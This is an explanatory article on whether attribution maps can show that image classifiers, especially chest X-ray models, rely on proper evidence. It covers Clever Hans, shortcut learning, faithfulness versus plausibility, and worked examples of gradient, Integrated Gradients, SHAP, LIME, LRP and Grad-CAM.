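# Can explanation methods show that a classifier is right for the right reason?

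## What would show that a classifier is right for the right reason?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as chest X-rays with pneumonia and those without. Most image classifiers today are neural networks. A training procedure produces their rule for sorting inputs by adjusting millions of numbers until the outputs match the labels on a set of examples, and a person can learn almost nothing about the rule by reading those numbers. Explanation methods are attempts to recover the rule. The most common ones for images, called attribution methods, score each part of an input by its importance to the model's output. Those scores, drawn as an image, make an attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap. Developers often present a map that highlights the lungs as proof that a pneumonia classifier uses the lungs. Whether it is proof depends on what would show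 that a classifier is right for the right reason.

### Clever Hans

The standard example of right answers on wrong grounds is Hans, a horse in Berlin who answered questions by tapping a hoof. His owner, a mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, spent four years instructing him, and by 1904 Hans seemed able to add, read, spell, tell the date and name musical notes. That September, thirteen people signed a report on him, including a circus manager, the director of the zoo and a professor of physiology. One had watched von Osten's head, another his eyes and others his hands, and nobody saw a signal. The report ruled out tricks and also unintentional signs, at least those "of the kind which are at present familiar".

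Pfungst's 1907 book *Clever Hans* describes a different kind of trial, which compared questions whose answer the questioner knew with questions whose answer nobody present knew. With number cards, Hans was right in 98 per cent of the 42 trials where the questioner knew the number and in 8 per cent of the 49 where he did not. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, and 29 of 31 when the men repeated the sums knowing the totals. Pfungst also fitted him with large blinders. Hans answered 2 of 35 questions correctly when he could not see the questioner and 89 per cent of 56 when he could.

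The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. The horse started tapping when the questioner bent forward slightly to watch its hoof, and stopped when he gave a tiny involuntary jerk upwards at the number he expected. Pfungst then made the movement on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent forward until the horse had tapped 14 times, and it stopped there. In ordinary demonstrations, someone who knew the answer was nearly always present, so repeating them could not have shown whether the horse worked out the answer or relied on that person.

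### Shortcuts

Classifiers have the same problem, which researchers call the Clever Hans effect. In one well-known case, a model recognised photographs of horses by a watermark. Training data are the labelled examples from which a model learns its rule. Test data are examples that the developers hold back to score the model. A feature is any property of an input that the rule can depend on, such as the outline of a lung or a letter in the corner of an X-ray. A shortcut, such as the watermark, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection to the task.

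Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied a pneumonia-detection model using 158,323 chest radiographs from three institutions. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) made the case a standard example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They recount that the model could identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so identifying the hospital helped a great deal in predicting the diagnosis. The model performed surprisingly badly at new hospitals.

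The usual test score could not have revealed this. Geirhos and colleagues show why with a toy network that sorts stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always sit at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A classifier could sort them by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by position. Nothing in the pictures singles out shape, though people regard it as the obvious rule. Developers normally make their test set by splitting one collection at random, so the test pictures follow the same pattern and all three rules give the right answers. More pictures from the same source would not help tell the rules apart. The experimenters found that the network had used position by breaking the link between position and object, after which its accuracy fell to chance.

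DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) later found the same gap in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They trained networks that did well on held-out radiographs from their own dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from other hospital systems. They saw the same pattern when they trained on a second dataset, although its images came from a single region and they had expected it to contain fewer shortcuts.

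Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, used planted shortcuts, which experimenters add to the data so that they know what the model has learned. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added a cue to the class: a coloured square in the corner, a matching type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. As the cue matched the class more often, accuracy rose on test images from the same source but fell on test images where the cue appeared at random, so a developer who measured only same-source accuracy would have missed the decline.

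### Four claims

The statement "the map shows that the model is right for the right reason" combines several claims, and a reader can accept one and deny the next.

The weakest evidence is plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what a human expects to see. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) gives a medical example, in which a plausible map for pneumonia highlights the areas of the lung where a radiologist would expect signs of the disease. Researchers can measure plausibility by how much the map overlaps with an expert's outline.

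Faithfulness is how well an explanation describes what the model computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that human approval is not evidence of faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether the explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions as a result, even though the explanations don't describe anything the classifier does. Their worst case is a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

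Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it leaves something out. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg expect that strict faithfulness will probably never be found, and they want researchers to establish how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. Attribution maps also assume that the parts of an input contribute independently. This assumption fails for a model that responds to a hospital tag only when the image is also dark, because no single number for the tag's contribution is then correct. Researchers have no true answer to compare an explanation with, so they use indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

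A hospital wants to know whether the model relies on proper evidence across the inputs it will meet. A map describes how the model treats one image, but the hospital's question covers thousands of patients, some of them at sites that have contributed no images yet. Calculations on the model also can't determine which evidence is proper. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) defines a spurious signal as one with no meaningful connection to the process that generates the data, and leaves it to domain experts to decide which signals those are. For example, a radiologist knows that a hospital tag on a hand X-ray has no clinical bearing on the patient's age. A perfectly faithful map of a model that reads the tag would highlight the tag without showing that it is irrelevant.

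In the clothing experiment, training a model to place more attribution on the object did little to improve its accuracy when the shortcut was scrambled. Dembinsky and colleagues tested training procedures that use a human-supplied outline of the object. Some of these penalize the model during training when attribution falls outside the outline. The penalties raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with the shortcut scrambled by at most 1.6 points. Another procedure does not constrain the attribution map and instead trains the model on extra images that contain only the object. It raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points and shifted the model's reliance towards the object, most clearly where the shortcut occupied a separate part of the image.

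Faithfulness scores did not track whether a model relied on the right features. In one setting with a strong background shortcut, training on the bare object improved both accuracy and reliance, yet the faithfulness score fell for all six explanation methods that Dembinsky and colleagues tried. A model that had learned the coloured square could still have highly faithful maps, because they highlighted the square. The images were small and synthetic, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to radiology, but one clear example is enough to show that faithfulness and correct reliance can diverge, and these experiments provide several.

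The remaining claim is that the disease, or whatever else the model predicts, works the way the model does. This claim matters less to a hospital that wants diagnoses than to a scientist who trains a network, finds that it relies on some feature, and concludes that the feature plays a part in the disease.

### Why a perfect model and a perfect map are not enough

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that the scientist's conclusion would not follow even if both the model and the explanation were perfect. Here *f* is the real relation in the world, *h\** is the trained model that approximates it, and *g\** = *E*(*h\**) is the explanation that a method *E* computes from the model. Reliability is agreement between the outputs of *h\** and the outcomes of *f*, and faithfulness is agreement between *g\** and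 *h\**. Neither calculation uses the structure of *f*, meaning the causes and mechanisms behind its outcomes, so a model that shares that structure and a model that does not can score the same on both.

The first of three cases is the COVID-19 networks. The maps highlighted, among other things, the letters that mark the left or right side of a radiograph, and swapping those letters between images confirmed that the networks used them. The maps were faithful, but they showed the letters the same way they showed clouded lung. Telling the two apart took knowledge of where the images came from and what radiologists examine. Testing the networks at new hospitals did at least reveal the fault.

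Validation scores cannot expose a shortcut that holds in every population anyone can test. Oh and Jin use the example of a patient's position during imaging, which they assume always goes with the diagnosis. A model that uses position and a model that uses signs of disease would then give the same prediction for every available patient. Adding a hospital would expose the shortcut only if the link broke there, which the assumption rules out. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish the models, but by assumption no such patient is available. An experimenter would have to edit the disease into an image while keeping the position fixed, or find a ward that images everyone in one position. Both methods require prior knowledge of the disease or of where the link breaks.

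In Oh and Jin's last case, which involves no shortcut, two models agree with the world on every possible input, but only one reaches its outputs by the same process as the world. Similarly, two programs can return the same product for every pair of numbers, one by repeated addition and the other by looking it up in a table. A faithful explanation describes each model correctly, but only one of the descriptions is also true of the world. A scientist who happens to have the matching model believes something true about how the world works, but her evidence would have been just as good if she had the other model. Oh and Jin do not count a belief that is true by luck as knowledge.

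One reply is to build the known causes into the model's design, so that a faithful description of the model must also describe the world. Oh and Jin grant that this can work. But the structure then comes from the designer's assumptions, not from the model's accuracy or the map's faithfulness, and the model may still work differently from the world in details finer than those the design fixes.

The argument seems sound, partly because its claims are modest. It allows that a faithful map can suggest a hypothesis, provided that outside theory or experiment gives some reason to take the suggestion seriously, and that prediction alone does not require a shared mechanism. Most buyers of a diagnostic classifier therefore don't need the claim about the world. The positioning case still matters to them, because a model that relies on posture is using improper evidence, however well it performs in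 validation.

### Detecting and certifying

To certify a model, as the term is used here, is to support the claim that it relies on proper evidence, with a stated error rate and scope. Detecting a shortcut requires much less. Jacovi and Goldberg point out a similar difference in tests of faithfulness, where one suitable counterexample is enough to disprove it, but a proof could mean checking a very large number of inputs or even all of them. The same is true of claims about a model's reasons. If a pneumonia model changes its diagnosis with the hospital's token, it does not rely only on proper evidence, however many other images it handles well. It may still use the lungs as well, since the COVID-19 networks lost half their performance at new hospitals, not all of it. But a search that finds no shortcut does not prove that the model relies only on proper evidence.

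The more likely a search is to detect a shortcut if there is one, the stronger the evidence when it finds nothing. Let *s* be the probability of detection, and suppose for simplicity that the search never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds that the model uses a shortcut by 1 − *s*. Starting from even odds, a search with *s* = 0.9 lowers the probability to about 9 per cent, while one with *s* = 0.2 lowers it only to about 44 per cent.

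The September commission's search had a very low *s*. Its members were attentive and one was a professional in animal tricks, but Pfungst reports that people who did not know what head movements to look for never noticed them, however closely they watched. Blinders worked better, but only when they were big enough. With an earlier, smaller pair, Hans was right in 72 per cent of the 39 trials in which nobody could be sure whether he had seen the questioner. Von Osten counted such trials as unseen, which made it seem that Hans needed no visual cue.

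Attribution maps also need testing before anyone relies on one that shows no shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts in medical images and in photographs of dogs, and found that the methods they tested could not conclusively detect a model's reliance on a shortcut that the user did not already suspect. The maps also sometimes highlighted a shortcut that the model did not use. A bright patch over a hospital tag is therefore a reason to suspect that the classifier relies on the tag, but confirming this requires showing that the tag changes the output.

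*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the general requirement as independence, meaning that a check supports an explanation only if it could also have refuted it. Pfungst's trials met this requirement. If Hans had tapped the right numbers when nobody present knew them, Pfungst was ready to conclude that the horse could think. A radiologist's approval of a map that covers the lungs fails the requirement as a check on the model's reasons if a model that reads the token could have produced the same map.

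| Claim | Evidence it needs | What cannot replace that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The map looks right (plausibility) | Agreement between the map and what experts mark | High accuracy |
| The map describes the model (faithfulness) | Tests of the map against the model's own behaviour, on wrong answers as well as right ones | Expert approval of the map |
| The model relies on proper evidence across the inputs it will meet | Cases from the intended setting in which proper evidence and shortcut point to different answers, and domain knowledge to tell one from the other | Accuracy on test data from the same source, or faithful maps of a few images |
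| The world works as the model does | Independent theory, or experiments on the phenomenon itself | Any degree of accuracy and faithfulness together |

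## How are the maps made, and what does each measure?

Attribution methods measure different things, so two correct maps of the same model and the same image can highlight different places. To see why, it helps to know roughly how an image classifier works. It gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest one. It computes these scores through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, then adds the products and a constant called the bias. In most image networks, the unit then replaces a negative result with zero, using the function max(0, x), known as a ReLU (rectified linear unit).

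A function of two inputs, small enough to work out by hand, already separates most of the methods:

f = max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₁ − 1) + 0.2·x₂

Suppose that *f* is a pneumonia score, x₁ is the brightness of a hospital's token on the X-ray and x₂ is the amount of clouding in the lung. The first two terms together rise from 0 to 1 as x₁ rises from 0 to 1, then stay at 1. An X-ray with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 scores 1.2. The baseline, the reference input for the comparison, is an image with no token and a clear lung, (0, 0), which scores 0. The model therefore relies mostly on the token, which contributes 1.0 of the 1.2 points.

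| Method | Question that its number answers | Token, lung |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | How fast does the score change if this pixel changes very slightly? | 0, 0.2 |
| SmoothGrad | How fast does it change on average, over noisy copies of the image? | 0.006, 0.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | How much of the score's rise comes from this pixel while the whole baseline image turns evenly into the actual one? | 1, 0.2 |
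| SHAP | How much does the expected score change when this part becomes known, averaged over all orders of revealing the parts? | 1, 0.2 |
| LIME | What weight does this part have in the linear formula that best imitates the model on copies with parts blanked out? | 1, 0.2 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | What share of the score reaches this pixel if every unit divides its share among its inputs by their contributions? | 1, 0.2 |
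| Guided backpropagation | How strongly does this pixel feed the score along active routes, ignoring every negative signal on the way back? | 1, 0.2 |
| Grad-CAM | Which regions contain the patterns that raise the score, as recorded in a late layer of the network? | needs an image |

### The input gradient and saturation

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a case where the answer is obvious. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, S(I) = w·I + b, the size of each weight would be the importance of its pixel. A real network is not a weighted sum, but close to a given image I₀ it behaves almost like one, with weights

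w = ∂S/∂I, evaluated at I₀.

These derivatives make up the input gradient. A single backward pass through the network computes them by applying the chain rule layer by layer, from the score down to the pixels. To draw the map, Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of each derivative, and for a colour image they keep the largest value across the three colour channels at each pixel. The bright pixels are those where a small change would move the score most.

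In the worked example, the derivative is 1 − 1 = 0 for the token and 0.2 for the lung. The gradient map therefore highlights the lung and not the token, although removing the token would cut the score from 1.2 to 0.2. The map would reassure a developer who hoped the classifier relied on the lung.

The cause is saturation, which happens when a feature has already contributed all it can to the score, so a small change in the feature doesn't change the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives nearly the same case, a network that computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, yet its gradient at x = 2 is zero.

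The gradient is correct here, because dimming the token slightly would leave the score at 1.2. But this doesn't show that the model ignores the token. People who ask whether a classifier relies on a hospital's token usually want to know what would happen if the token were removed, and the gradient doesn't measure that.

### SmoothGrad, and how numbers become pictures

Gradient maps of real networks are speckled, with bright pixels scattered over areas that mean nothing to a person. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, conjectured that much of the speckle comes from the gradient fluctuating over tiny distances. They took one image, added noise too faint to see, and tracked the derivatives for a single pixel on the way from the first version to the second. The network classified every intermediate image correctly, but the derivatives swung widely. Their remedy is to average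 the gradient map M over *n* noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + noise), with the noise drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

In "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise", the maps looked best when the standard deviation of the noise, σ, was 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range, and averaging over more than 50 noisy copies of the image changed them little. The same averaging works with other gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients.

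SmoothGrad does little about saturation. If the token's brightness can run from 0 to 2, 20 per cent noise has a standard deviation of 0.4. Only about 0.6 per cent of the noisy copies then have a token dim enough for its derivative to be 1, so the average derivative is about 0.006. Raising the standard deviation to 1 would increase the average to 0.14, but the token in this image is already at full brightness, so half of the noisy copies have a token brighter than any real one. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies such out-of-range samples as a source of noise in their own right.

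Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye which maps looked best, because they had no true answer to compare them with. One of their two criteria, that the highlights should lie on the object and not on the background, tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

They also describe choices made after the calculation that change what a viewer sees. An attribution is negative when a brighter pixel would lower the score, and a map of absolute values shows evidence for and against the class in the same colour. They preferred absolute values for ordinary photographs, because a ball is still a ball whether it is dark on a bright background or bright on a dark one, but the gradients in the two cases have opposite signs. A few pixels usually have far larger values than the rest, and the map can look almost entirely black unless the software caps those values, for example at the 99th percentile.

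### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by measuring the gradient all the way from the baseline x′ to the input x, on a straight line between them:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

The image is the baseline at α = 0, the actual input at α = 1, and a blend of the two in between. If the baseline is black, the blends look like the input at increasing brightness. The integral is the average gradient over these blends, and the factor in front is the change in the pixel's value from baseline to input.

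The token's derivative is 1 for the first half of the path, while its brightness is below 1, and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the token's attribution is 1. The lung's derivative is 0.2 along the whole path and the distance is 1, so its attribution is 0.2. The two attributions add up to 1.2, the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score. This property is called completeness.

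It also provides a check on the arithmetic. Software approximates the integral with a sum over many steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the total with the difference in scores and adding steps if the two don't match. They usually needed 20 to 300 steps to get within 5 per cent. In the example, five equal steps give the token 0.8 and a total of 1.0, clearly short of the difference in scores, while 51 steps give 0.98 and a total of 1.18.

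Integrated Gradients explains the difference in score between two images, while the gradient measures how the score would respond to a small further change. The token can therefore have an attribution of 1 even though making it brighter at this point would not raise the score. Integrated Gradients comes closer to answering the hospital's question, but only if the baseline represents the absence of the feature in doubt.

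### The choice of baseline

Changing the baseline from (0, 0), which has no token, to (1, 0), which has a faint one, lowers the token's attribution from 1 to 0. With a baseline of (0.5, 0), the attribution is 0.5. The model and the image are the same in all three cases, and each attribution is correct for its own baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise using a baseline that scores near zero and conveys no signal. For object recognition, they use a black image. They say an image of pure noise would also work, but black may give cleaner edges. A near-zero score alone is not enough, because an adversarial example, an image with tiny changes designed to fool the network, can score zero for "elephant" and still leave traces in the attributions when used as a baseline.

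A more awkward problem is that the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero wherever a pixel equals the baseline, so that pixel gets zero attribution however the model uses it. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same effect in methods that multiply the gradient by the input. If black is coded as 0, the map for a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

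Black carries information on an X-ray. Air looks black, and a collapsed lung leaves a pocket of air in the chest, so a map made with a black baseline assigns almost nothing to the area that a radiologist would examine for that diagnosis. With a white baseline, a pure white token would get zero instead. The code can also change the baseline unnoticed. Many networks receive images from which the software has subtracted the average training image, as Simonyan and colleagues did, and for these networks an input of all zeros represents that average image, not a black one.

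A common remedy is to average the attributions over many baselines, such as a sample of real images. A pixel then automatically gets zero only if it matches every baseline. But what the attributions measure now depends on the sample, as is explicit in SHAP.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their formula from game theory, where the Shapley value divides the winnings of a team among its members. The members here are the parts of the input. Let v(S) be the score that one would expect from knowing only the parts in the set S. With M parts in total, the attribution of part *i* is

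φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is what part *i* adds to the parts already known. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the parts in S come before *i*.

In the worked example, the token and the lung can be revealed in two orders. Revealing the token first raises the score from 0 to 1, and revealing the lung then raises it to 1.2. Revealing the lung first raises the score from 0 to 0.2, and revealing the token then raises it to 1.2. The token adds 1 and the lung adds 0.2 in both orders, because the two don't interact in this model.

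When cues interact, SHAP and Integrated Gradients can give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(x₁, x₂), which needs both cues, at the point (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Along the straight line from the baseline to the point, x₁ is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit, (1, 0). In the Shapley calculation, whichever cue is added second raises the score from 0 to 1, so each gets 0.5. They call the preference between the two results somewhat subjective, and it is hard to see what fact about the model could settle it.

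A network usually can't run on an image with parts missing, so computing v(S) requires filling the gaps. This is usually done by putting in values from a set of background images and averaging the scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that, if a model's score is the sum of separate contributions from each part, the SHAP value of a part is its own contribution minus its average contribution over the background. Suppose a token adds 1 to the score and appears in a proportion *p* of the background images. Its SHAP value in an image that has it is 1 − *p*. If every background image comes from the same hospital and has the token, the value is 0, even if the model uses nothing else. This is also correct, because the token does not distinguish this patient from the background patients. A SHAP map can show a hospital's token only if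 the background includes images without it.

Background sets are often small. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) used 50 random radiographs from the training hospital's test set.

How the gaps are filled also matters a great deal for shortcuts. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as a conditional expectation, which fills the gaps only with values that occur alongside the known parts. Bilodeau and colleagues note that most software instead draws the missing values independently of the known parts. Suppose half the patients in a hospital have both visible signs of disease and a token, and the other half have neither. One model outputs 1 when it sees the signs, and another outputs 1 when it sees the token. The SHAP values for a sick patient are as follows.

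| Way of filling the gaps | Model that reads the signs: signs, token | Model that reads the token: signs, token |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional on the known parts | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Independent of the known parts | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 |

With conditional filling, knowing the token is equivalent to knowing the signs, so both get equal credit in both models and the values are the same for each model. Independent filling gives the models different values, but it requires running them on patients with signs and no token, who do not exist in this hospital. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that such mixed inputs, unlike anything in the training data, could produce artefacts.

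The number of sets S doubles with each added part, so an exact calculation over the pixels of an image is infeasible. SHAP software for images instead samples the sets, groups pixels into larger regions, or uses faster approximations designed for particular types of network.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed fitting a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single prediction. For images, LIME first divides the picture into superpixels, patches of similar adjoining pixels. It then makes many copies of the picture with some patches blanked out, records the network's score for each, and fits a linear formula g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is 1 if patch *i* is present and 0 if it is blank. The weights φᵢ are the attributions. They minimise

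Σ π(z) · [score of the copy z − g(z)]² + Ω(g),

where π(z) gives more influence to copies close to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the formula simple. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 copies for each explanation.

The worked example has four possible copies, with scores of 1.2, 1, 0.2 and 0. The formula 1·z₁ + 0.2·z₂ fits these scores exactly, so LIME without a penalty gives the same values as Integrated Gradients and SHAP.

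That agreement depends on what replaces the blanked patches. Lundberg and Lee describe replacing a patch with the average of neighbouring pixels, while Chapagai and colleagues set it to zero. If the replacement for the token had a brightness of 1.5, the score would not change and LIME would give the token a weight of 0. The replacement plays the same role as the baseline in Integrated Gradients, though users less often recognise it as a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly note that methods that sample only near the input are not guaranteed to leave the flat part of the function.

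A linear formula also can't reproduce an interaction. For a model that scores 1 only when both of two patches are present, equal weighting of the four copies gives each patch 0.5 and the constant −0.25. The formula then predicts 0.75 for the full picture, and the actual score is 1. Lundberg and Lee showed that with no penalty and one particular choice of π, the same regression returns the Shapley values:

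π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ],

where *k* is the number of patches present and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* patches out of M. With ten patches, a copy that shows a single patch counts 70 times as much as a copy that shows five. This version is called Kernel SHAP. LIME's own weights are a matter of judgement, so its results generally differ from the Shapley values.

### Rules for the backward pass

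Layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation also work backwards from the score to the pixels, as the gradient does, but with different rules.

Layer-wise relevance propagation treats the score as a quantity to share out. The output unit begins with the whole score as its relevance, and each unit passes its relevance down to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If input *j* has activation aⱼ and reaches unit *k* through the weight wⱼₖ, the simplest rule is

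Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ ] × Rₖ

In the example, max(0, x₁) contributes 2 to the output, the term with max(0, x₁ − 1) contributes −1, and the lung contributes 0.2. The first two terms both depend on the token, so the token receives 2 − 1 = 1, and the lung receives 0.2. Variants of the rule give different results. For example, if the bias of −1 inside the second unit also takes a share of the relevance, the token receives 0 and the bias receives 1.

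Another network computes the same function in a different way:

f = 1 − max(0, 1 − max(0, x₁)) + 0.2·x₂

Its output equals that of the first network for every possible input. At (2, 1) the outer ReLU outputs zero, so the token's route contributes nothing and the rule above assigns the entire 1.2 to the lung. The gradient, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME give the same results for both networks. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this dependence on how the network is written a defect of layer-wise relevance propagation, since training can arrive at either form by chance. A person who wants to know about the internal computation might accept the dependence. But a method that attributes most of the score to the token in one network and none of it in an equivalent network is not much use for determining whether the score depends on the token.

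Guided backpropagation changes how the backward pass treats a ReLU. Let *u* be the value that entered the ReLU when the network processed the image, and *r* the signal that arrives from above on the way back. The ordinary gradient lets *r* through if *u* was positive. An older method, the deconvolutional network, lets it through if *r* is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both:

signal passed down = r if u > 0 and r > 0, otherwise 0.

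For the first network, guided backpropagation gives the token 1, the same as Integrated Gradients, but for an unrelated reason. The gradient is zero because one path through the network contributes +1 and another contributes −1, and guided backpropagation discards the negative path. If the second term of the function were −3·max(0, x₁ − 1), brightening the token would lower the score with a slope of −2, but guided backpropagation would still give +1. For the rewritten network, it gives 0.

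Smilkov and colleagues found the guided maps the sharpest of those they compared, though prone to fail on images with plain backgrounds. They also seemed the worst at separating two objects in one picture. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a photograph of a dog and a cat for which the guided maps for "dog" and "cat" are nearly identical. A map that hardly changes with the class is weak evidence of why the network chose that class. Researchers later used randomisation tests to check whether such maps depend on what the network has learned at all.

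### Grad-CAM and class activation maps

Grad-CAM works on a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. Each layer of a convolutional network produces feature maps, which are grids that record how strongly a certain pattern appears at each place. The last maps are coarse. One of Chapagai and colleagues' networks turns a 320-by-320-pixel radiograph into 1,024 feature maps of 10 by 10 cells, so each cell corresponds to a 32-by-32-pixel square.

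Let Aₖ(i, j) be the value of feature map *k* at position (i, j), and *y* the score of the class. Grad-CAM first gives every feature map a weight, the average gradient over its Z positions, and then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ·Aₖ(i, j))

Software then stretches this small grid over the image, which is why Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because these probably belong to other classes, and found that keeping them made the maps worse at locating objects. To recover fine detail, they multiply the result by a guided backpropagation map, producing Guided Grad-CAM, which shows a tiger cat's stripes as well as its outline. But the fine detail comes from the guided map, which is nearly the same for the cat and the dog, so sharp stripes are weak evidence that the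 network used stripes to choose the class.

Grad-CAM generalises the class activation map, introduced by Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. The earlier method applies only to networks that average each of the last feature maps into a single number and feed the averages to a linear output layer. Other networks had to be rebuilt and retrained first, which in most cases lowered their accuracy by 1 or 2 percentage points. For networks with the required structure, a short derivation shows how the map relates to the score.

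Let wₖ be the weight that the output layer gives to feature map *k*, and *b* its bias. The score is

y = Σₖ wₖ · [ (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) ] + b

Both sums are finite, so their order doesn't matter, and the sum over feature maps can move inside:

y = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ [ Σₖ wₖ·Aₖ(i, j) ] + b

The expression in the square brackets is the class activation map, M(i, j). Therefore

average of M = y − b.

Zhou and colleagues give the same result in a slightly different form. They add up the cells instead of averaging them and set the bias to zero, so their map sums to the score.

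Suppose an image is divided into a grid of four cells. One feature map responds to clouded lung, with values 4, 0, 0, 0, and another responds to clear lung, with values 0, 0, 2, 2. The output layer gives them weights of 1 and −0.5 and adds a bias of 0.1. Both feature maps average 1, so the score is 1 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The class activation map is the weighted sum of the two feature maps, which is 4, 0, −1, −1. Its average is 0.5, which equals the score minus the bias.

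Chapagai and colleagues conclude that such a map spatially rearranges the evidence already in the score and is not an independent measurement of the decision. If a network wrongly gives a healthy patient a high pneumonia score, the map has to contain a lot of positive evidence somewhere, because the score fixes its average. The presence of a bright patch therefore adds no information beyond the score, but its location does, as Chapagai and colleagues point out, because a patch over the lung and an equal patch over the token give the same average.

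For these networks, Grad-CAM is the class activation map with the negative cells set to zero and every cell divided by Z. The division does not change the pattern. In the four-cell example, only the 4 remains. If the evidence for clear lung were twice as strong, the score would fall from 0.6 to 0.1, but the Grad-CAM map would stay the same.

The position of a bright patch can also mislead. The output layer receives only the average of each feature map, so shuffling the cells of every feature map in the same way would make the resulting map look entirely different without changing the score. And because each layer combines neighbouring positions from the layer before, after many layers a cell over the lung can be bright because of information from far outside the lung.

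## What have maps caught, and what did the catching?

Much of the reputation of attribution maps comes from a few cases in which they highlighted a real shortcut. In the best-known cases, the researchers also had other evidence, such as knowledge of the training pictures, an edited image or data from a second hospital. An experiment with watermarked photographs of cats and dogs later suggested that some maps might have highlighted the same place even if the model had learned no shortcut.

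### Wolves in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a deliberately bad classifier. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

"Why Should I Trust You?" then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using. After seeing the same pictures with LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

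The explanations clearly helped these students. But the experimenters already knew without a map that the classifier used snow, because they had built the shortcut in and checked it on the 60 photographs. The two mistakes were also strong clues, since in both the snow pointed to one animal and the body to the other. No students saw explanations of a classifier that ignored snow, so the study can't show how often a map would lead people to wrongly suspect a classifier of using it.

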